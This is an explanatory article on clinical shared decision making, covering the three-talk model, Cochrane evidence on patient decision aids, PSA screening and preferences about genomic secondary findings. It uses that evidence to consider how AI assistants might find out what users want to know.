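# Lessons from clinical shared decision making for how AI assistants deliver information

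## Shared decision making and the terms it supplies

In shared decision making, a clinician and a patient choose medical care together, using the evidence on the options and what matters to the patient. It developed as an alternative to paternalism, in which the doctor decides on the patient's behalf. *What do we mean by partnership in making decisions about treatment?* (Charles, Whelan and Gafni, 1999) described paternalism as the dominant approach for many decades. Researchers have since run randomized trials of ways to inform patients and find out what they want. The results are now relevant to AI assistants, which are conversational systems built on large language models that explain health, money and law to large numbers of people. Their designers have to decide how an assistant should learn what a person wants to know before explaining it, a question medicine has studied for longer.

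### One test and three ways to decide on it

A 58-year-old man with no symptoms could have a PSA test for prostate cancer. The test measures prostate-specific antigen, a protein in the blood. A high level can mean cancer, but infections and other harmless causes also raise it. Testing finds some dangerous tumours early, but it also leads to false alarms, biopsies, and the discovery of slow-growing tumours that would never have troubled him. Treating those tumours can leave him incontinent or impotent.

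His clinician might add the test to a routine blood order and mention it afterwards. The American Urological Association's *Early Detection of Prostate Cancer* (2023, amended 2026) discourages this, and equally discourages never mentioning the test. Or she might give him all the information and leave the decision to him. She could tell him that in a large European trial, 1.4% of the men invited for screening had died of prostate cancer after 23 years, compared with 1.6% of the others (*The PSA Screening Test and Humility*, Sensible Medicine). She could add that 28% of the screened men had at least one positive result and that only 24% of the biopsies found cancer (*Extended ERSPC Analysis Demonstrates Long Term Mortality Benefit of PSA Screening*, The ASCO Post).

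In a joint decision, the clinician gives the patient much of the same information but asks what he thinks of it. He tells her that not knowing would bother him more than a biopsy would. She explains what she thinks follows from that, and they agree on a test now and a second conversation if the result is high.

A clinician and a patient might decide about the same blood test in any of three ways. If the clinician orders it without asking him, she decides by her own priorities, possibly without either of them noticing. If she gives him the figures and leaves the choice to him, he decides by his own priorities, but nobody has helped him connect them to the numbers. If they discuss it together, they use both her knowledge of the evidence and his knowledge of his own life to make the choice.

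*Shared decision-making in the medical encounter* (Charles, Gafni and Whelan, 1997) defines shared decision making by four elements: at least two people, the physician and the patient, take part; both share information; both work toward a consensus on the preferred treatment; and they agree on which treatment to implement. The recital of figures fails the second element because information flows only one way. Charles and her co-authors had in mind life-threatening illness with several possible treatments and much uncertainty, but the urologists' association recommends almost the same four elements for the PSA test. Their later paper, *Decision-making in the physician-patient encounter*, distinguishes the shared approach from a paternalistic and an "informed" one, allows for mixtures, and notes that the approach may change during a visit.

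Medical bodies disagree about how much the decision to have a PSA test should depend on the patient's preference. The *Clinical Summary* from the US Preventive Services Task Force, a panel that issues screening recommendations, leaves the decision to each man aged 55 to 69 and advises against screening from 70. The American Cancer Society (2026) used to recommend shared decision making for most men, but in November 2026 it began directly recommending a test every two years from 50 to 69 for men at average risk, citing stronger evidence of benefit and better ways of avoiding needless biopsies and treatment. Under the new policy, clinicians start from a recommendation but must still make sure that a man understands the benefits, limitations and harms before he starts screening. In The Cancer Letter's *ACS strengthens recommendation for prostate cancer screening* (2026), the physicians Otis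 Brawley and Ian Schonman expect many people to take in the endorsement and miss the limits.

### The three-talk model

The 1997 definition helps an observer judge whether two people shared a decision, but a clinician in the middle of an appointment needs to know what to say next. *Shared Decision Making* (Elwyn, Frosch and colleagues, 2012) proposed a sequence of "choice talk", "option talk" and "decision talk". After a long consultation, *A three-talk model for shared decision making* (Elwyn, Durand and colleagues, 2017) revised the sequence, replaced "choice talk" with "team talk", and gave a sample line for each step.

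In team talk, the first step, the clinician makes clear that a choice exists, offers support and asks about the patient's goals. The sample line is "Let's work as a team to make a decision that suits you best." The clinician tells the man of 58 that some men have the test and others reasonably decline it, and that she will help him whichever he prefers. She offers support because, as the 2012 paper warns, patients who receive all the responsibility at once may feel abandoned, and some at first decline any part in the decision.

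In option talk, the clinician and patient compare the alternatives, here a test now or no test. In the 2012 version, the clinician finds out what the patient already knows and whether it is correct. If he believes that a high PSA means cancer, she can correct that with the biopsy figure. She can then give the possible benefit in the same terms for both options: over 23 years, about 14 prostate cancer deaths per 1,000 men invited for screening and about 16 per 1,000 men not invited. She might add that a diagnosis need not lead straight to surgery. Lin (2023), in *Task Force to Revisit Prostate Cancer Screening Recommendations*, reported that immediate surgery or radiotherapy had shown no mortality benefit over active surveillance, meaning regular monitoring, in the 15 years after diagnosis of localized cancer. This is also the step for a patient decision aid, which is a leaflet, video or program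 that states the decision, gives the options with their benefits and harms, and helps the patient weigh them.

In decision talk, the clinician asks the patient what he wants: "Tell me what matters most to you for this decision." He may have come in thinking that a blood test can do no harm. Elwyn and his co-authors call that an initial preference. The purpose of the whole conversation is to replace it with an informed preference, which may or may not favor the same choice. He can decide on the spot, ask for her recommendation, or go home and think.

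The model is based on consultation rather than a trial. Of the 153 people who completed the 2017 survey of interested groups, seven identified themselves as patients. Among 316 practising doctors, 67% agreed that the model was easy to understand and 59% that it could help in clinical practice. Real consultations follow it loosely. *How shared is decision‐making in multidisciplinary tumour conferences with patient participation?* classified what people said at meetings where specialists discussed a cancer case with the patient present. Option talk made up 78% of the conversation, decision talk 17% and team talk 5%. These shares are a crude measure, since one sentence can tell a patient that he has a choice, but the researchers also found that the professionals did not explicitly invite patients to join in. Some of the clinicians interviewed for *Examining How Technology Supports Shared Decision-Making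 in Oncology Consultations* recognized their own practice in the model but treated option talk and decision talk as a single process. An AI assistant that answers a question with a well-organized list of options and their pros and cons is likewise doing little besides option talk.

### Four things to find out about a person

The clinician's questions in these conversations are of different kinds, and it helps to keep them apart.

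| What to find out | What it covers | Example question |
|---|---|---|
| Circumstances | Facts about the person that change the options or the odds, including what he already believes | Has your father or a brother had prostate cancer? |
| Information preference | What he wants to hear, in how much detail and with how much of the uncertainty | Would you like just the main point, or the figures as well? |
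| Role preference | How much of the deciding he wants to do | Do you want to choose this yourself, or shall I recommend something? |
| Values | How much each feature of the options matters to him | Which would trouble you more, a missed cancer or a treatment you did not need? |

An answer to one of these questions does not settle the others. Two men can have the same age, family history and test options and still choose differently for good reasons. In ODPHP's *Prostate Cancer Screening Recommendations* (2017), a US government health page, Krist says of the task force's draft recommendation that screening may suit men who are more willing to accept its potential harms, while men who are keener to avoid them may decline it. A clinician who knows a man's circumstances can therefore tell which figures apply to him, but not whether he should be screened.

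How much patients want to know can also differ from how much of the decision they want to make. Elwyn and his co-authors observed in 2017 that patients may well want to know about their options without taking on the entire responsibility for the decision. Another patient may insist on deciding for himself but want only two sentences of information. If a patient asks his clinician to decide, she still needs to know his values to choose well for him, arguably more than if he were choosing himself.

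A stated information preference also has a limit. The decision-relevant minimum is the set of facts a person needs to make an informed choice, whether or not he asks for them. For the PSA test, it arguably includes the fact that a positive result often turns out not to be cancer. A man who wants "just the main point" is asking for brevity and should still be told this.

### Planned questions and open ones

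Structured elicitation means finding out what a person wants or needs through planned questions or choices, whether from a form, a clinician or an assistant. In free-form prompting, the usual way of using an assistant, the user types whatever they like and the assistant answers without planned questions. Many interactions fall between the two. For example, an assistant may reply to an open question with a single clarifying question, which is a specific question it asks so that it can tailor its answer to the user.

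Patients who commented on the three-talk model for *Participative development and evaluation of a communication skills–training program for oncologists* thought its structure made clinicians less likely to forget something central, such as the alternatives, but could also disturb the flow of the conversation. Whether planned questions are worth that disturbance depends a good deal on how we measure what they achieve.

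Measured understanding is what a person can state or apply correctly when tested, and felt understanding is how well informed they say they are. A man can leave the clinic thinking he understands the PSA test and still mistakenly believe that most men who go on to a biopsy have cancer. A clinician would discover the error by asking him how many biopsies in a hundred find cancer, but not by asking whether everything was clear.

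The evidence that the American Urological Association cites covers both how informed people feel and how much they know. In a 2017 review of 105 studies, people who used decision aids felt more knowledgeable, better informed and clearer about their values. A 2019 review of 19 randomized trials, all on the PSA decision, found a small increase in knowledge, on low-quality evidence. It also found a small decrease in decisional conflict, a questionnaire score for how unsure, uninformed or unclear about their values people feel when choosing. The reviews cover different sets of studies, so comparing them does not measure a gap between feeling informed and knowing more. Still, the contrast is reason enough to check whether a claim that a tool "informs" people is based on what they knew or how informed they felt.

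### How to read the trials

In a randomized trial, researchers assign people to groups by chance, so the groups differ at the start only by luck. If their outcomes later differ by more than luck would explain, the likely cause is whatever the researchers did differently. The European trial assigned men either to an offer of repeated PSA tests or to no invitation.

A risk ratio divides the share of people with an outcome in one group by the share in the other, so a ratio of 1 means no difference. For prostate cancer deaths the ratio was 0.87 (roughly 1.4% divided by 1.6%), or 13% fewer deaths. Subtracting the same two shares gives a less striking figure, a reduction of 0.22 percentage points, or one death prevented for every 456 men invited.

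The 95% confidence interval around the ratio ran from 0.80 to 0.95. Loosely, these are the values that fit the data reasonably well. More exactly, if researchers repeated a trial many times, about 95% of the intervals they calculated this way would contain the true value. The interval here excludes 1, so chance alone is a poor explanation for the result. It is still fairly wide in practical terms, since the number of men invited per death prevented could plausibly be anywhere from 306 to 943.

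For scores on a scale, researchers usually report a mean difference, which is one group's average minus the other's. If people who used a decision aid averaged 70 out of 100 on a knowledge test and the rest averaged 60, the mean difference would be 10 points. For a mean difference, 0 means no effect, so an interval from 4 to 16 would suggest a real effect, while one from −2 to 22 includes 0 and would leave it uncertain whether there was one. These intervals don't account for flaws in the trial itself, such as many people dropping out of one group.

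### What a typed question leaves out

Suppose the man of 58 types "Should I get a PSA test?" into an assistant instead of seeing his clinician. His question leaves out his age and family history, and the right answer depends on both: the task force advises against screening at 72, while the American Cancer Society recommends a yearly test for Black men from 45. It also doesn't show whether he wants a sentence or a table of figures, whether he wants a recommendation or information to help him decide for himself, or how he would feel about a biopsy. Short questions like this rarely include any of these things. A clinician would have his record open and could watch his face as she spoke.

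An assistant could try to guess the rest from earlier conversations or from what similar people tend to want. Di Palma, De Benedictis and colleagues (2026), in *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making*, argue against relying on such guesses. They say AI may suggest possible priorities or prompt questions, but it must not replace what a patient says now, if the patient is able to say it. They cite a review of 67 studies on AI and patient values, in which the systems tended to predict patients' preferences and seldom helped patients understand and express them. Their framework is a proposal based on 21 sources coded by one author, and nobody has yet tested its effect on patients. It also assumes that a clinician can check the system's output and ask the patient directly. Di Palma and colleagues note that patients increasingly use generative systems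 before or after a consultation, when no clinician is there.

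## Patient decision aids and what 209 trials found

Long before AI assistants existed, people used tools such as patient decision aids to prepare for medical decisions without a clinician in the room. In *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions*, Stacey, Légaré and colleagues (2017) reviewed 105 of the many randomized trials of these aids, in 89 of which patients used the aid to prepare for an appointment. They distinguish decision aids, which deal with one decision, from health education, which explains a condition in general terms.

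### A decision aid for a spot on the lung

A pulmonary nodule is a spot on a chest scan, up to 3 cm across. Routine health examinations in China find nodules in up to a quarter of people. Only about 6% of the nodules are malignant, but doctors often cannot tell at first which ones. The patient can have CT scans every three to six months, which are non-invasive but may delay treatment if the nodule is cancer. A biopsy or surgery may settle the question sooner, but both carry a risk of complications, and surgery may prove unnecessary.

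Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested an aid for this decision at a hospital clinic in Xi'an (*Effects of nurse-led shared decision-making support based on a decision aid*). The aid is an illustrated paper tool that a nurse and a patient go through face to face, after a physician has spent about ten minutes introducing the suitable options, giving recommendations and answering questions.

The nurse takes the patient to a quiet room, finds out what he needs to know, and uses the aid to explain what a nodule is. They then compare scheduled scans, biopsy and surgery, which the aid describes under the same headings: what the procedure involves, its possible benefits, risks and limitations, and how well it identifies cancer. The shared headings make it harder to dwell on the benefits of one option and the risks of another.

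The next step is values clarification, an exercise in which the patient works out what matters to him by rating the importance of each option's benefits and risks. One patient might give a high rating to avoiding an operation, and another to knowing for certain within a month. The nurse asks about the patient's concerns, corrects misunderstandings and helps him identify the option he prefers, without saying which she would choose. The aid has a place to record the final decision. A patient who is still undecided can take more time, and the nurse contacts him about a week later.

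### What happened to the patients who used it

The trial included 98 people with a newly found nodule whose doctor had offered them at least two options and who had not yet chosen one. The researchers assigned 47 of them to the aid and the nurse's consultation, which took about 20 minutes. The other 51 had routine care, in which they saw the physician and a nurse then gave them practical instructions for the option they had chosen.

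Immediately afterwards, the average decisional conflict score was 22.9 in the aid group and 48.0 in the routine care group. On a seven-question quiz worth 70 points, the aid group scored about 30 points higher, equivalent to about three more correct answers. Six months later, the aid group was still 20 points ahead, and the gap had narrowed mostly because the routine care group had learned more. Patients in the aid group were less distressed at three months, but by six months the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

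Yuan and colleagues also report that 73% of the aid group completed at least one recommended diagnostic procedure, compared with 49% of the routine care group. Those percentages match 33 of 45 patients and 23 of 47, so they seem to leave out a few people in the trial.

These effects are large, but there are several reasons to be careful with them. The research team wrote its own quiz to cover the options in the aid. They measured knowledge and decisional conflict only after the intervention, so they could not check whether the two groups started out equal on either. The patients knew which group they were in, which could have affected the main outcome, how sure they felt. The aid group also had an extra 20 minutes with an attentive nurse. A conversation of the same length without the aid might have reassured some of them too, but the trial had no group to test that.

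### The 2024 review, outcome by outcome

Cochrane, an international organization that publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence, has pooled the trials of decision aids since 2003. The latest edition of its review, *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (Stacey, Lewis and colleagues, 2024), combined 209 trials with 107,698 participants and covered 71 different decisions. Heart and circulation treatments were the most common subject, with 22 trials, and 15 trials dealt with prostate cancer screening. The search for trials ended in March 2022, so the review does not include the lung nodule trial.

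The reviewers rated how certain they were of each result. A "high" rating means that further research is very unlikely to change their confidence in the estimate. A "moderate" rating means that further research is likely to affect their confidence and may change the estimate.

| Outcome, compared with usual care | Trials (people) | Result (95% confidence interval) | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge, 0 to 100 | 107 (25,492) | 11.9 points higher (10.6 to 13.2) | High |
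| Accurate risk perception | 25 (7,796) | Risk ratio 1.94 (1.61 to 2.34) | High |
| Informed, values-congruent choice | 21 (9,377) | Risk ratio 1.75 (1.44 to 2.13) | Moderate |
| Feeling uninformed, 0 to 100 | 58 (12,104) | 10.0 points lower (7.7 to 12.3) | High |
| Feeling unclear about values, 0 to 100 | 55 (11,880) | 7.9 points lower (6.0 to 9.7) | High |
| Leaving the decision to the clinician | 21 (4,348) | Risk ratio 0.72 (0.59 to 0.88) | High |
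| Decision regret, 0 to 100 | 22 (3,707) | No difference: 1.2 points lower (3.1 lower to 0.6 higher) | High |

In the 2017 edition, about 27 of every 100 people in the usual care groups accurately judged how likely the outcomes were. At that starting rate, the newer risk ratio of 1.94 means that about 52 of every 100 people who use an aid would judge the chances correctly (confidence interval 43 to 63). That is about 25 more than with usual care, but about 48 would still get them wrong.

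Sonoda and Uppugunduri (2024), in *Decision Aids for Patients Facing Health Treatment or Screening Decisions*, a summary for family doctors, also report a gain of 25 in 100 for risk perception, and they put the gain for values-congruent choice at 18.6 in 100. Combined with the risk ratio, the second figure implies a rise from roughly 25 people in 100 to 43, so more than half of those who used an aid still did not make a values-congruent choice.

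To measure who made the decision, most trials asked patients to pick a statement describing their part in it. The reviewers sorted the answers into decisions controlled by the patient, shared with the clinician, or controlled by the clinician. In the 2017 edition, aids reduced clinician-controlled decisions and increased patient-controlled ones (risk ratio 1.28), but made no difference to the number that patients called shared (0.95, interval 0.83 to 1.10). So the aids seem to have made patients more active without making decisions more collaborative. The figures don't show whether patients had the role they wanted.

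Decision aids have no consistent effect on which option people choose. In the 2017 edition, fewer men chose a PSA test after using an aid (risk ratio 0.88), while more people with diabetes started a new medicine (risk ratio 1.65). In one trial with emergency patients who had chest pain, 58% of those who used an aid went on to a cardiac stress test, compared with 77% of those who didn't. *Decision Aids for Prostate Cancer Screening Choice*, a 2019 review of 19 trials, found no statistically significant effect on whether men had the PSA test or discussed it with their physicians.

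### How researchers score knowledge

Trial teams measure knowledge with a quiz and record the percentage of right answers. In the 2017 edition, people averaged 57% with usual care and 70% with a decision aid. The 11.9-point gain in the newer edition is a little more than one extra right answer on a ten-question quiz.

As in the lung nodule trial, the quizzes cover information in the aid, which one group has just read and the other may never have seen. Most trials gave the quiz soon after people used the aid, so the results are good evidence that people take in what it tells them, at least for a while. They are weaker evidence that people learned the facts they most needed, because an aid may leave those facts out. The review of prostate screening aids found that they typically didn't say how accurate the screening tests are. A man could get full marks on a quiz about such an aid without knowing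 that a high PSA often turns out not to be cancer.

The quality of the quizzes is also uncertain. *Are We Improving?* (Trenaman, Jansen and colleagues, 2021) examined the measures in 49 trials. Of 48 knowledge measures, 20 had no earlier publication. The trial reports gave evidence of reliability, such as whether answers to different questions were consistent with each other, for six of the 48, and evidence of validity, meaning that the quiz measures what it is supposed to, for only one. The review did not look beyond the trial reports, so some of the quizzes may be better than this suggests.

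A validity check can be simple. In an older trial that Trenaman and colleagues use as an example, the researchers gave their quiz on enlarged prostates to 12 urology nurses as well as to the patients. The nurses got 85% of the answers right and the patients 48%, which is about what one would hope for if the quiz measured knowledge of the subject.

### How researchers score a values-congruent choice

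A values-congruent choice matches what the person says matters most to them. Most of the trials that measured it used the Multi-Dimensional Measure of Informed Choice, which combines a knowledge quiz, a scale for attitude to the option, and a record of what the person did. In the trials that Stacey and colleagues pooled in 2017, to count as having made a values-congruent choice, a person typically had to score above the midpoint on the quiz and act in line with their attitude, such as by being screened if they favored screening or declining if they opposed it.

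Because the score combines the two requirements, it can rise when only one of them improves. Suppose a man has a poor opinion of the PSA test, declines it, and gets 45% on the quiz. He fails the measure because he knows too little. If an aid raises his quiz score to 60%, he passes, and the trial would count him as someone the aid helped to make a values-congruent decision, even though his attitude and choice haven't changed.

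Some evidence suggests that this accounts for much of the result. In the 2017 edition, ten trials used a combined measure, and their pooled risk ratio was 2.06. Six others compared people's choices with their values without considering knowledge. The reviewers could not pool these six, but they found no difference between aids and usual care. There were some signs of benefit. In a trial on weight-loss surgery, for example, choices and values aligned more quickly right after people had used the aid. Still, the contrast suggests that the aids did more to make choices informed than to match them to people's values.

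An attitude is also a rough stand-in for a person's values. A man who favors screening because he has thought about what he would do with a positive result gets the same attitude score as one who favors it because his brother told him to go.

The certainty rating for this outcome has risen from low in 2017 to moderate. Cochrane's *Patient decision aids to help people who are facing decisions* explains that it is no higher because only 21 of the 209 trials measured the outcome. Cochrane New Zealand's *Do decision aids help people make decisions about healthcare* notes that no study in the review measured whether people went on to have the outcomes they had hoped for and avoided the ones they feared. The closest evidence is on regret, which trials asked about weeks to months after the decision. People who had used an aid regretted their choices about as much as those who had not.

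### What decisional conflict measures

People completing the Decisional Conflict Scale rate how far they agree with statements about a decision. *Establishing the effectiveness of patient decision aids* (Sepucha, Borkhoff and colleagues, 2013) gives two examples: "I understand the options" for the treatment in question, and "It is clear which benefits and harms matter most to me." Scores run from 0 to 100, with higher scores meaning more conflict. People who score 25 or less tend to go through with their decisions, while those who score above 38 tend to put them off.

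The table's results for "feeling uninformed" and "feeling unclear about values" come from two parts of this scale, both of which measure how people feel. In 2017 Stacey and colleagues noted that the first part measures people's comfort with their knowledge, not their actual knowledge, so they reported the quiz results separately. Aids improved both this comfort and quiz scores by roughly ten points on average, so felt and measured understanding rose together in these trials. But these are group averages, and many trials measured only one of the two. Some individuals could therefore have come away confident and wrong, and the scale would count them as successes.

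The scale is at least better documented than most knowledge quizzes. Trenaman and colleagues found that trials often described its performance in detail, and that these descriptions accounted for much of the good reporting they saw.

### How far to trust the pooled results

Of the 209 trials, 34 had a high risk of bias on at least one count. More often, the reports gave too little detail for the reviewers to judge. In 161 trials, the reviewers could not tell whether the participants and staff knew who was in which group. A decision aid is difficult to hide from the person reading it, and people who know they received one may say they feel better informed for that reason alone. This is a bigger worry for the decisional conflict scores than for the quizzes. In 100 trials, the reviewers could not tell whether the researchers had reported every outcome they measured or only the ones that came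 out well.

In the 2017 edition, the reviewers removed the 12 trials with a high risk of bias, and the results stayed the same overall. In 2024 they compared the trials from that edition with the 104 added since, and the effects went in the same direction in both groups. But the size of the effects varied widely between trials, and Stacey and colleagues advised in 2017 against applying the pooled figure to any particular condition.

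The trials are limited mainly by their comparison groups. "Usual care" could mean general information, a risk assessment, a summary of a clinical guideline, information on another topic, or nothing at all. When a trial in the 2017 edition had more than two groups, the reviewers used the pair with the strongest contrast. Many trials therefore compared people who had organized facts and a set of questions to think about with people who had little of either. Such a trial can show that a decision aid works as a whole, but it cannot separate the effect of the facts from the effect of the questions.

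The aids also differed in content. About 90% of those in the 2017 edition gave the probabilities of the outcomes, but only 57% had an explicit exercise for clarifying values. The pooled results therefore mix aids that had people consider what mattered to them with aids that mostly gave information. An aid can also consist almost entirely of questions, as the Ottawa Hospital Research Institute's *Ottawa Personal Decision Guide* does. This two-page form is for use with any decision, so it has no facts about particular treatments. Its questions include "Do you know the benefits and risks of each option?", with a suggestion that anyone who answers no should list their questions and where they might find the answers.

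Organized facts probably account for a good part of the gain in knowledge. In the 2014 edition of the Cochrane review, aids raised knowledge scores by 13.3 points compared with usual care. Detailed aids raised scores by only 5.5 points more than simpler aids, which also gave patients organized information. The reviewers have since dropped the comparison between detailed and simpler aids to narrow the review's focus. That comparison is more relevant to AI assistants, because people who type a question already get facts in the answer. Trials that vary only the values exercise can test whether questions about values add anything to the facts.

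Yuan and colleagues tried to explain statistically why their decision aid had helped. Once they adjusted for patients' knowledge and their satisfaction with taking part, being in the aid group no longer predicted decisional conflict. They concluded that the aid worked mainly through those two factors. But they measured knowledge, satisfaction and conflict at the same time, so patients may have felt satisfied because they were less conflicted. The satisfaction questionnaire also covered information and communication, which overlaps with what the Decisional Conflict Scale covers.

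### Consultation time and use outside trials

When clinicians used an aid with the patient during the visit, the visit was 1.5 minutes longer on average (interval 0.8 to 2.2, from eight trials). When patients used the aid beforehand, the reviewers found no difference in visit length, but that result comes from only five trials with 420 people, and its interval runs from about eight minutes shorter to two minutes longer. Neither figure includes the time patients spent with the aid on their own.

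The way an aid asks about values can considerably change how long a visit takes. The largest increase in the 2017 edition came from a trial on atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, where visits with the aid were 23 minutes longer than those without it. The aid used the standard gamble, in which the patient repeatedly chooses between a guaranteed state of health and a gamble on a better or worse one. The nurse's consultation in the lung nodule trial took about 20 minutes, in addition to the physician's time.

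The gains in the table are worth an extra minute and a half. According to Cochrane's announcement of the 2024 edition, more than 90 clinical guidelines have referred to the review, but putting the aids into practice remains a challenge. Researchers in a trial make sure that patients receive the aid, while in an ordinary clinic somebody has to remember that it exists, find it, and make time to talk about it.

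Légaré, Adekpedjou and colleagues (2018), in Cochrane's *A review of activities to help healthcare professionals share decisions about care*, reviewed 87 studies, published up to June 2017, of ways to get clinicians to share decisions more often. The studies tested training courses, reminders, leaflets, decision aids and combinations of these. The reviewers were uncertain whether any of them work, because the evidence was of low or very low certainty. The studies were often poorly reported, and in many the comparison group may have picked up some of the same training or materials.

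Their results also depended on who was judging. Where studies had targeted clinicians and patients together, outside observers rated shared decision making 1.10 standard deviations higher than with usual care (interval 0.42 to 1.79). Patients reported a difference of only 0.13, with an interval that included zero. Training and other measures for clinicians alone produced a similar split, 0.70 according to observers and 0.03 according to patients. The observer and patient figures come from partly different studies, and the low certainty applies to both. But clinicians may well have learned to do what is on an observer's checklist without their patients feeling any more involved.

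## What a person wants to know, and the choice not to know

Lesley Degner, a Canadian nursing researcher, and her colleagues developed the Control Preferences Scale to measure role preference, or how much of the deciding a patient wants to do. The patient picks the arrangement he would like best from five:

1. The patient decides alone.
2. The patient decides after seriously considering the doctor's opinion.
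3. The patient and the doctor share responsibility for the decision.
4. The doctor decides after seriously considering the patient's opinion.
5. The doctor decides alone.

None of the five options on this scale covers information, so a clinician who knows where a patient stands on it still has to ask what the patient wants to know.

However much a patient says he wants to know, he still needs at least the facts required to make his decision. A patient considering chemotherapy can reasonably decline to hear how long people in his position usually live. It is harder to see how he could choose well without knowing whether the treatment aims to cure him or to give him more time. If he leaves the choice to his doctor, he needs fewer facts, though he should arguably still know enough to judge whether he wants to leave it to her.

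### Patients who want all the information

Most patients say they want to know everything. In *Information needs of patients with cancer*, Jenkins, Fallowfield and Saul (2001) surveyed 2,331 patients at UK cancer centres. They found that 87% wanted all possible information, good and bad, and 98% wanted to know whether their illness was cancer. The answers did not differ significantly by tumour site or treatment aim. The few patients who preferred to leave the details to the doctor tended to be over 70. Even they wanted to know certain specific things, so a clinician who took that preference literally would have told them too little.

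Later research on genetic results shows a similar desire to know. Vears, Minion and colleagues (2021), in *Return of individual research results from genomic research*, reviewed 221 studies and found strong interest in receiving results, above all those that could change a person's care. But 58% of the studies asked about a hypothetical situation, where people could say yes without having to face any results.

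It is hard to test whether someone who asks for everything wants each particular fact, because a clinician can rarely ask about a fact without hinting at it. Genetic testing is an exception, because clinics often ask patients in advance which kinds of results they want.

### The categories of secondary finding

Genomic sequencing reads much or all of a person's DNA, usually to find the cause of an illness. It can also reveal results unrelated to the reason for the test, which researchers call secondary, incidental or additional findings. Someone who has sequencing for an immune disorder might learn that she has a high risk of breast cancer. Some laboratories search for such findings, while others report only those they come across.

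The Genomics ADvISER, an online decision aid from St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto, sorts secondary findings into five categories. *Factors influencing NCGENES research participants' requests for non-medically actionable secondary findings*, by Roche, Griesemer and colleagues, describes a similar scheme from a North Carolina sequencing study. Most of the examples here come from that study.

| Category in the Genomics ADvISER | Example | What a result could mean |
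|---|---|---|
| Medically actionable results, including responses to medicines | A BRCA1 variant, which raises the risk of breast cancer | Doctors can offer prevention, monitoring or treatment |
| Risks of common diseases | Typical heart disease or diabetes | Usually a risk close to average, and routine advice on diet and exercise |
| Rare disorders caused by a single gene | Adult polycystic kidney disease | Doctors can treat some symptoms of some conditions |
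| Early-onset diseases of the brain and nervous system | Some inherited forms of Alzheimer's disease | Usually no prevention or effective treatment |
| Carrier status | Cystic fibrosis | Usually no illness in the carrier, but a possible risk for children |

These boundaries are partly a matter of judgment. The Toronto team counted responses to medicines as medically actionable, and a French study, described below, treated carrier status as actionable because it can affect plans for a pregnancy. The North Carolina team did neither. Patients may draw the line somewhere else. In the North Carolina study (NCGENES), "medically actionable" referred to what a medical professional can do, according to *Incidental Findings with Genomic Testing*, whereas patients may be thinking of what they could do themselves. A person who learned that she was likely to develop an untreatable disease could still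 retire early or move closer to her children.

### General answers and specific choices

NCGENES tested fairly directly whether people follow through on a general wish to know. The researchers offered 155 adults, who had already received their main test results, six further categories of result that doctors could do little or nothing about. The participants read a brochure about the categories, and a geneticist and a counsellor then spent about 20 minutes explaining them. Immediately afterwards, 76% said they intended to ask for at least some of the results, but only 32% ever did. The people who had intended not to ask for any did not change their minds.

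Some of the drop came from practical obstacles. Participants had to telephone to make a request, and some categories required a visit, although neither distance from the clinic nor having a job explained who followed through. Of the 36 people who explained why they had not asked, seven had misunderstood how to do it and nine had been busy or had forgotten. But 15 had reconsidered how useful the findings would be, and five were worried about the emotional burden. People who changed their minds over the six months may not have wanted the findings much to begin with, or they may have thought harder about the choice.

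Among the 50 who did ask, 27 wanted all six categories, 11 wanted everything except rare, severe diseases of the brain and nervous system, and 12 chose other combinations. So nearly half of the people motivated enough to telephone left something out. Roche and colleagues suspect that the categories were too complex for some participants to tell apart, in which case these figures would underestimate how selective people might be.

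The French study gives clearer evidence that people can want useful results without wanting all results. Viora-Dupont, Robert and colleagues (2024), in *Expectations, needs and mid-term outcomes in people accessing to secondary findings*, report that 340 of 435 patients or their families (78%) asked for secondary findings, all of which were in some sense actionable. The researchers then asked the participants whether laboratories should report conditions that nobody can treat or prevent. Only 36% of the mothers and 43% of the fathers were in favor, and more than a quarter of each had no opinion. The question was hypothetical, but the participants had already agreed to learn more than their test required.

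The results of two further studies appear to conflict on how many people want all findings. In an Australian study, *Participant Choice towards Receiving Potential Additional Findings* (O'Shea, Wood and colleagues, 2022), 195 of 210 people in a kidney disease project (93%) agreed to receive additional findings. In an English study, *Responsibility, identity, and genomic sequencing* (Boardman and Hale, 2018), 13 of the 31 people interviewed had accepted all findings, 12 had accepted some and six had refused them all.

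The English figures are not a refusal rate, because Boardman and Hale wrote to people who had declined and then telephoned them to learn why. The two projects also asked different questions. The Australian researchers asked for a yes or no about findings that nobody was looking for, and no one in the study received any. The English patients could choose separately whether to receive findings about their own health and findings about the risk to future children. All 12 who accepted only some chose the findings about their own health and refused those about future children, a distinction that a single yes or no would have hidden.

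The clinician who asks may matter as well. In the Australian study, 13 of the 15 refusals came from people who had discussed consent with a kidney specialist for adults, and none came from those who had seen a specialist for children. O'Shea and colleagues think the patients' ages could explain this, but they could not rule out an effect of the clinician. Across nine studies in the review *Secondary findings in hereditary cancer genes after germline genetic testing*, the share who opted in ranged from 69% to 100%, so a figure from one clinic is a poor guide to what the next patient wants.

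### A trial of the Genomics ADvISER

People who want only some kinds of result may need help telling the kinds apart. Bombard, Clausen and colleagues (2020), in *Effectiveness of the Genomics ADvISER decision aid*, tested whether the Toronto tool provides that help. They randomly assigned 133 people either to use the tool and then talk to a genetic counsellor, or only to talk to the counsellor. The participants had a personal or family history of cancer, and standard genetic tests had not found a cause. About 90% were women.

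The tool begins with a ten-minute video on sequencing and the five categories, followed by short questionnaires on the user's values, knowledge and needs. In both groups, the counsellor ended the telephone session by asking which categories the participant would like. The choice was hypothetical, since the researchers did not sequence anyone's DNA.

Decisional conflict, the main outcome, was almost the same in the two groups, and anxiety and satisfaction with the decision did not differ significantly. The people who used the tool knew more about secondary findings and the benefits of sequencing, but no more about its limitations. This is slightly concerning in a tool for deciding whether to be told, because someone who has learned mostly about the benefits may be more willing to say yes.

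Counselling sessions were 24 minutes shorter with the tool. That figure excludes the time patients spent on the video and questionnaires, so counsellors saved more time than patients did.

The result for decisional conflict looks worse than those in the Cochrane review, but everyone in this trial talked to a professional who explained the same categories, which made the comparison tougher than most usual care. A later study of an expanded version, *Impact of a digital platform on genetic counselling encounters*, had a similar outcome. Users answered 6.2 knowledge questions correctly after counselling and non-users 4.9, with no difference in decisional conflict, but the two groups may have differed in other ways.

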